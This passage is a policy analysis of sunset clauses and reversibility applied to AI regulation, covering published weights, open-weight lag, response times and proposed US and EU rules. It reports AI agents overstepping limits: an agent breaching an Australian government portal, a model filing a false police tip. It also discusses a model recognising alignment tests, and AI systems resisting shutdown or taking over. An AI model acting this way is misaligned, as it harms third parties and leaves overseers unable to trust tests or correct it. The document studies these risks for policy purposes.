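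An expiry date can also make a restriction easier to undo by changing how firms comply. Suppose a power station can meet a new limit by installing a scrubber that costs 50 million dollars and lasts thirty years, or by paying an extra 2 million a year for cleaner coal. If the rule is permanent, the cleaner coal costs an extra 60 million over thirty years, so the owner buys the scrubber. If the rule has an even chance of lapsing after ten years, the expected extra cost of the coal falls to 40 million, so the owner buys the coal instead. Pindyck expects firms and consumers to delay some investments in this way until they know whether the policy will continue.

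This is useful if the pollution may prove harmless, because less money is tied up in equipment. It is a disadvantage if the rule is meant to make firms build something new, because few companies would develop a safer lining for a market that might disappear when the rule expires.

### Do temporary measures end?

Expiry dates, often called sunset clauses, work only if legislators are willing to let measures lapse. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and Congress let the ban lapse in 2004. But Britain's income tax, which the government introduced in 1799 to pay for a war, still formally expires every April, and Parliament renews it each year.

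A temporary measure can also become permanent at its first review. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended the deadline briefly, then made fourteen of the powers permanent in 2006. It renewed the power to demand business records several times before letting it lapse in 2020.

These well-known cases show that an expiry date forces a decision without determining the outcome. That is still valuable if policies usually last because people stop paying attention to them. A sunset clause puts the policy back on the agenda and places the burden on those who want to keep it. But the cases can't show how often sunset clauses succeed, and none of them concerns an uncertain technological risk.

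Scheduled reviews have a better record in the cases described earlier, but mostly for strengthening policy. Reviews of the Thames plan brought deadlines forward, and the scientific assessments under the Montreal Protocol accompanied tighter controls. Neither case shows whether officials would loosen a restriction that proved unnecessary. Exit conditions like those on the escalation ladder would make loosening more likely, provided the rule also states who must collect the evidence and who will pay for it. Otherwise the regulator may reach the expiry date knowing no more than when it imposed the rule, and renew it for lack of a better option.

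Sunset clauses can let a necessary protection lapse because legislators are busy or deadlocked. When the restriction guards against irreversible harm, the safer default may be to continue it for a short, fixed period while they decide. The default should favour lifting a restriction that would itself do lasting damage, such as one about to bankrupt the only supplier.

### When waiting does not preserve the choice

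Both sides of this dispute appeal to keeping options open, one to delay the technology and the other to delay regulation. Waiting to regulate brings no information if people can learn only by going ahead, as with the technology in Gans's model. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delay can also be worthwhile if the action will become more beneficial, but that the benefits may instead shrink gradually or a brief opportunity may pass.

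The argument for waiting holds only if the later choice will be nearly as good as the present one, or if the information gained by waiting is valuable enough to make up the difference. In Pindyck's original case, waiting would lose its advantage if a ten-year delay reduced the value of the later policy by 15 per cent, for example because the engineers who could carry it out had moved abroad.

The same test applies to the city choosing between lining its pipes permanently, worth $5 million, and waiting for the research, worth $10 million. If half the pipes would rust beyond repair during the wait, waiting would also be worth only $5 million. If more than half would, the city should line its pipes now, even though it could never remove the lining.

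## What do these criteria imply for AI?

AI is too broad a category for a single estimate of reversibility. An airline that lets AI write its software would find this hard to undo, but it could hire programmers again. A company that posts a model online for anyone to copy cannot retrieve the copies. People who call AI irreversible usually mean one of five changes, and each needs its own T and τ.

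### Published weights

A trained AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off for every user within hours. If the company publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. Fully reversing the release would then require finding and deleting every copy, and nobody keeps a list of who has one. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

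Users can also remove the guardrails that normally make a downloaded model refuse dangerous requests (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). In Bergen's ranking, the main remedy left once a model is published is containment, such as fixing the software flaws the model could help people exploit.

Permanence also benefits users. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. A permanent copy of a harmless model is no reason to intervene, just as the lining that irreversibly stained the pipes blue was not.

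### The spread of capabilities

A dangerous capability can spread even if nobody publishes weights, because other developers learn to build similar models. Reversing the spread would mean stopping every developer and removing every published version. Protecting whatever the capability threatens is usually more realistic.

Cryptography is a current example. On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. New encryption will not protect data that adversaries have already copied, and *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade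 after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that they are already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test that adds the time needed to replace the encryption to the time the data must stay secret. If the total is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption, some secrets will leak.

Suppose a ministry needs five years to switch to new encryption, its files must stay secret for ten, and codebreakers will succeed in year twelve. Any file an adversary copies after year two will become readable while it must still be secret. T is therefore two years and τ is five, even though nobody can read the files until year twelve. Restricting AI might delay the codebreakers, but the ministry needs the new encryption either way.

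### Economic dependence

To reverse economic dependence on AI, organisations would need people who can still do the work, and the records and equipment it requires. Losing one supplier is much less serious than losing AI altogether. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) matched a score that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A firm that lost its closed model could switch to that one, but it would lose about three months of progress and have to pay to adapt its systems.

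Going without AI would be much harder for some firms. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) describes how heavily the AI company Anthropic relies on its own model. This doesn't prove lock-in, because the engineers who direct and review the work could presumably still write code themselves.

A fall in the number of people learning to program would be a better indicator, much like water companies dismissing their pipe-laying crews. American undergraduate computing programmes have lost 18 per cent of their students in two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). A degree takes about four years, so a shortage that employers discovered in 2030 could last until 2034. Enrolment could recover, and people learn to program in other ways, so these figures are an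 early sign that τ may be growing, but they aren't evidence that nobody could go back.

### Concentration of power

If a few companies or governments used AI to gain lasting power, courts, legislators or competitors would have to be strong enough to take it back. Taking power back can be slow even when the courts are independent. The American government sued to break up the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company did not split up until 1984. Taking it back could become impossible if the holders also controlled the institutions meant to restrain them.

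The evidence that AI is concentrating power is mixed. Open-weight models follow the leading models closely, so no company keeps a publicly available capability to itself for long. But developers may have more powerful models that they have not released. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI, 2026). These groups campaign for regulation, but a regulator who could not see the strongest models would have trouble judging how concentrated power had become.

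Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to a capability but makes its spread harder to reverse. A single reversibility score for AI would not show this tradeoff.

### Loss of human control

If an AI system could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, nobody might be able to reverse the situation. In Pols and Romijn's terms it would be universally irreversible, so only earlier action would help. To act in time, people need to be able to notice the problem, stop the system and manage without it. Economic dependence on the system could therefore close the correction window before the system is able to resist shutdown, much as stopping solar geoengineering could be disastrous because of the sudden warming that might follow.

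AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, exceeded their instructions several times in 2026, but in the known cases people could still stop them. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

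Good behaviour in tests may also reveal less than it used to. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A formula from Gans shows why this matters. If μ is the initial probability that a technology is harmful and *s* is the chance that a real harm would have shown up by now, then after a period without bad news the probability of harm is

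μ(1 − s)/(1 − μs).

With μ at 30 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, a quiet period lowers the probability to 18 per cent. If *s* is only 10 per cent, because a harmful system behaves well whenever its inputs resemble a test, the probability is still 28 per cent. Gans assumes that *s* equals the share of the economy using the technology, which would be too optimistic for a harm that the system could hide.

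### How long responses took in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later released:

| Step | Dates | Days |
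|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Total | | 88 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier. If so, detection was faster and reporting slower. The total of 88 days is a minimum for τ because it ends when staff confirmed the weakness rather than when they finished fixing it.

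The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for another week. But 83 of the 88 days had passed before the email arrived. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours of recording it, and the agency had reacted just as quickly, the total would have been 62 days.

The figure was similar in the second case. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). By 9 October, ten to fourteen weeks after the tip, Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

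Two cases are too few to establish a typical τ. Companies may catch other incidents within hours, and some may never come to light. But both companies were investigating their own systems and could stop them at once. A response that needed several companies or countries would probably take longer.

Legislation is slower still. The proposed SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in the US House of Representatives in November, would set federal safety standards for the most advanced models. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If Congress took another six months to pass the bill, τ would be two years for most of its protections. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, at least six months after the breach.

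Governments can move faster when they already have some authority. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a deadline less than four weeks after their article appeared. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and much easier than changing how a company trains its models.

### How long a capability stays closed

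The lag between closed and open-weight models is one candidate for T. It estimates how long people have to prepare between when a capability appears in a closed model and when anyone can download a model that has it.

The window for the capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, was 64 days. The model was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and people could download it from that day. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the most recent, but it is the wrong one for this purpose because it measures the lag on 3 December, which had grown by a day each day since the release while the model stayed the same.

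The same correction applies to Amazon Ergo, which was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed its score four weeks earlier, so Ergo's release closed no window. For the other four releases that Raschka discusses, the time left after an 88-day response would have been:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Spare time with τ at 88 days |
|---|---|---|
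| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | −24 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | −17 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | 7 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 42 days |

The response would have been late in two of the four cases. This is a very small sample, and τ comes from a data breach rather than from the spread of a capability.

Other measures give longer windows. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index of capabilities, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months, and the British government analysis that Semafor reported estimates four to seven.

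*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. This may be because developers of open models tune them to tests they can see. If so, the public scores understate how much time there is before open models catch up.

With a six-month window, an 88-day response to a new hacking skill would leave about three months. But a new law that took 18 months would be too late on all of these estimates, so lawmakers would have to settle the rules before the capability appeared. This is the usual argument for fixing triggers in advance.

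The timing rule, which starts a response at t* − τ, suggests a fairly modest response for AI, in which the developer of a closed model warns defenders about its new hacking skills. If defenders need 88 days to fix their software and an open model might match a new skill 64 days after the closed model's release, the developer should warn them at least 24 days before that release. If the lag were 130 days, the developer could wait until the release. The warning is a small burden and does not require deciding whether open weights are good or bad.

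### Forecasts of a deadline

Estimates of the time left before AI might escape human control are much less certain. Three forecasts from November 2026 give an idea of the disagreement:

- The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported from the Hinton Lectures.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.
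- The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

None of these three dates is an estimate of T. They are forecasts of different events, and only Christiano's concerns a loss of control. People might keep control of an AI that outperformed every expert, and they might lose their last chance to correct an AI long before a takeover, for example if they had come to depend on it.

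They can still show what an 18-month delay might risk, assuming an intelligence explosion would close the correction window. If Erdil's 20 per cent chance of an explosion by the end of 2028 is spread evenly from now until then, the chance of one in the next 18 months is about 15 per cent. If the danger instead rises steadily from zero, the chance is about 11 per cent.

Christiano gave no percentage for a takeover. If "high" means 30 to 60 per cent, spread evenly over three years, the chance within 18 months is 15 to 30 per cent. So the two may disagree less about the next 18 months than dates such as 2029 and 2040 suggest. But the comparison depends on a guess about what Christiano meant, and on treating an explosion and a takeover as equally final.

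Patel forecasts that AI could match the best human researchers in about 24 months. If that closed the correction window, Congress would have to pass a law with an 18-month delay within about six months, by the middle of 2027, for it to take effect in time.

### What sets off the existing rules

The largest AI developers' safety policies have their own triggers, which mostly depend on a model's capabilities. A company tests each new model and strengthens its safeguards if, for example, the model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon.

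Reversibility has a limited role in some of these policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The criteria determine which dangers the company tests for, but how strongly it responds depends on what the model can do, not on how much time is left to respond.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy came close to comparing T with τ. The company committed to pause training more powerful models if its progress outpaced its ability to put the required safety measures in place. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, critics cited that decision in a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

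The European Union's AI Act uses reversibility more explicitly. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" when it decides whether to add a use of AI to the high-risk list. But under the same article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so for the most serious uses reversibility again becomes a yes-or-no test instead of a matter of degree.

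The Act as adopted in 2024 also shortens the reporting deadline for some irreversible harms. Providers of high-risk systems normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. By comparison, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already recorded.

These rules will have little practical effect for some time. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 and 12 months, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but leaves people who rely on the protections waiting longer.

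The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, which serves as a proxy for capability. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further and lists difficulty of reversal among the features of a systemic risk, along with harm that develops too fast for safeguards to keep up. It also asks companies to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. This estimate forecasts a capability, but a regulator could subtract τ from the estimated date to set a date for action.

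In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. These correspond roughly to the monitoring level of an escalation ladder. The federal proposals would go further:

| Proposal | What would set off government action | Role of reversibility or time left |
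|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or an emergency | None as a trigger, but the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Every release of an advanced model would need approval | None |
| FRONTIER Act | An evaluation that finds a model dangerous | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of large-scale harm | Only through the word "imminent" |

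The entries for the first three follow Hashim and colleagues' descriptions. The fourth relies on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

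The growth limit in the SAFE AI Act would be unusual because it could lengthen T directly. The government could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. If an AI were due to reach a dangerous level in 12 months, halving its rate of progress would extend that to 24 months, leaving enough time for an 18-month response. The outline doesn't tie the limit to a comparison between T and response time, but a regulator could use one to set it.

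Emergency powers usually depend on how imminent the harm is. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An earlier bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

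Waiting for an immediate danger is reasonable when a company can switch the model off within hours, because τ is very short. It works poorly for published weights, because the danger may become immediate only after thousands of people have a copy, when an order to the developer would achieve little. A rule based on reversibility would therefore require stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes weights than before it offers the same model on its own servers.

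A short τ must also hold in practice. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the current proposals don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure. Officials could test it with a drill. If a hospital network needed three weeks before it could operate safely without a model, τ would be three weeks, however quickly the developer could turn the model off.

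### The case against acting early

Some harms of AI may come to light only through use, as Gans assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic learned about both 2026 incidents because their agents had access to the live internet. A law keeping the agents offline would have prevented the incidents, but the companies might then have missed the weakness until many more people were using such agents. This is a good argument for supervised trials but a weaker one for wide release, because in both cases the companies discovered the problem during internal work.

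The damage was also small. Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, and the Philadelphia police site marked the false tip as spam. Someone who expects AI to fail in this way will reasonably prefer to fix problems as they arise. But the incidents provide little evidence about systems that can resist correction, because none of these agents was known to have that ability.

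Early restrictions may also fail because other developers continue. If one company paused for 18 months, its rivals would have far more time than the open-weight developers in Raschka's comparison needed to catch up. The pause might reduce the danger from the company's own models, but it would do little to stop the capability from spreading. This is a serious argument for dropping a unilateral commitment, but it also strengthens the case for rules that apply to every developer.

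The usual comparison between false and missed alarms has to allow for this weakness. If we take Erdil's 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and assume that the explosion would be disastrous, a moratorium that worked perfectly would be worthwhile if a missed alarm did more than four times as much harm as a false one. If the moratorium prevented the disaster only one time in ten, a missed alarm would have to do more than forty times as much harm. A catastrophe that killed millions of people might well be that harmful, but the regulator would need evidence that the moratorium would work even one time in ten.

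Gans's paper on the direction of innovation offers another reason for restraint. When one version of a technology is ahead, society can prepare for possible harm by funding a rival version or by improving the leader until its benefits outweigh the harm. The second approach, which Gans calls doubling down, can be better. Applied to AI, it would mean spending more on making the leading systems useful and less on alternatives. But the main model assumes that the benefits of two improvements are enough to offset the harm. That might be true of biased hiring software, but the harm from a permanent loss of control would be too large to offset this way.

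Liability for harm, which Gans often prefers to bans, does not require officials to know T. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but nobody could collect damages from a developer after a takeover.

Acting early can also lock in a bad rule. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft could prevent stronger regulation later and might make dangerous models harder to block than they are today. The draft would also override some state laws. A licensing system might concentrate power in the firms it was meant to restrain if only the largest companies could afford to comply. Both risks are reasons to prefer early measures that officials can easily revise, such as incident reports and shutdown drills, over a permanent framework written in a hurry.
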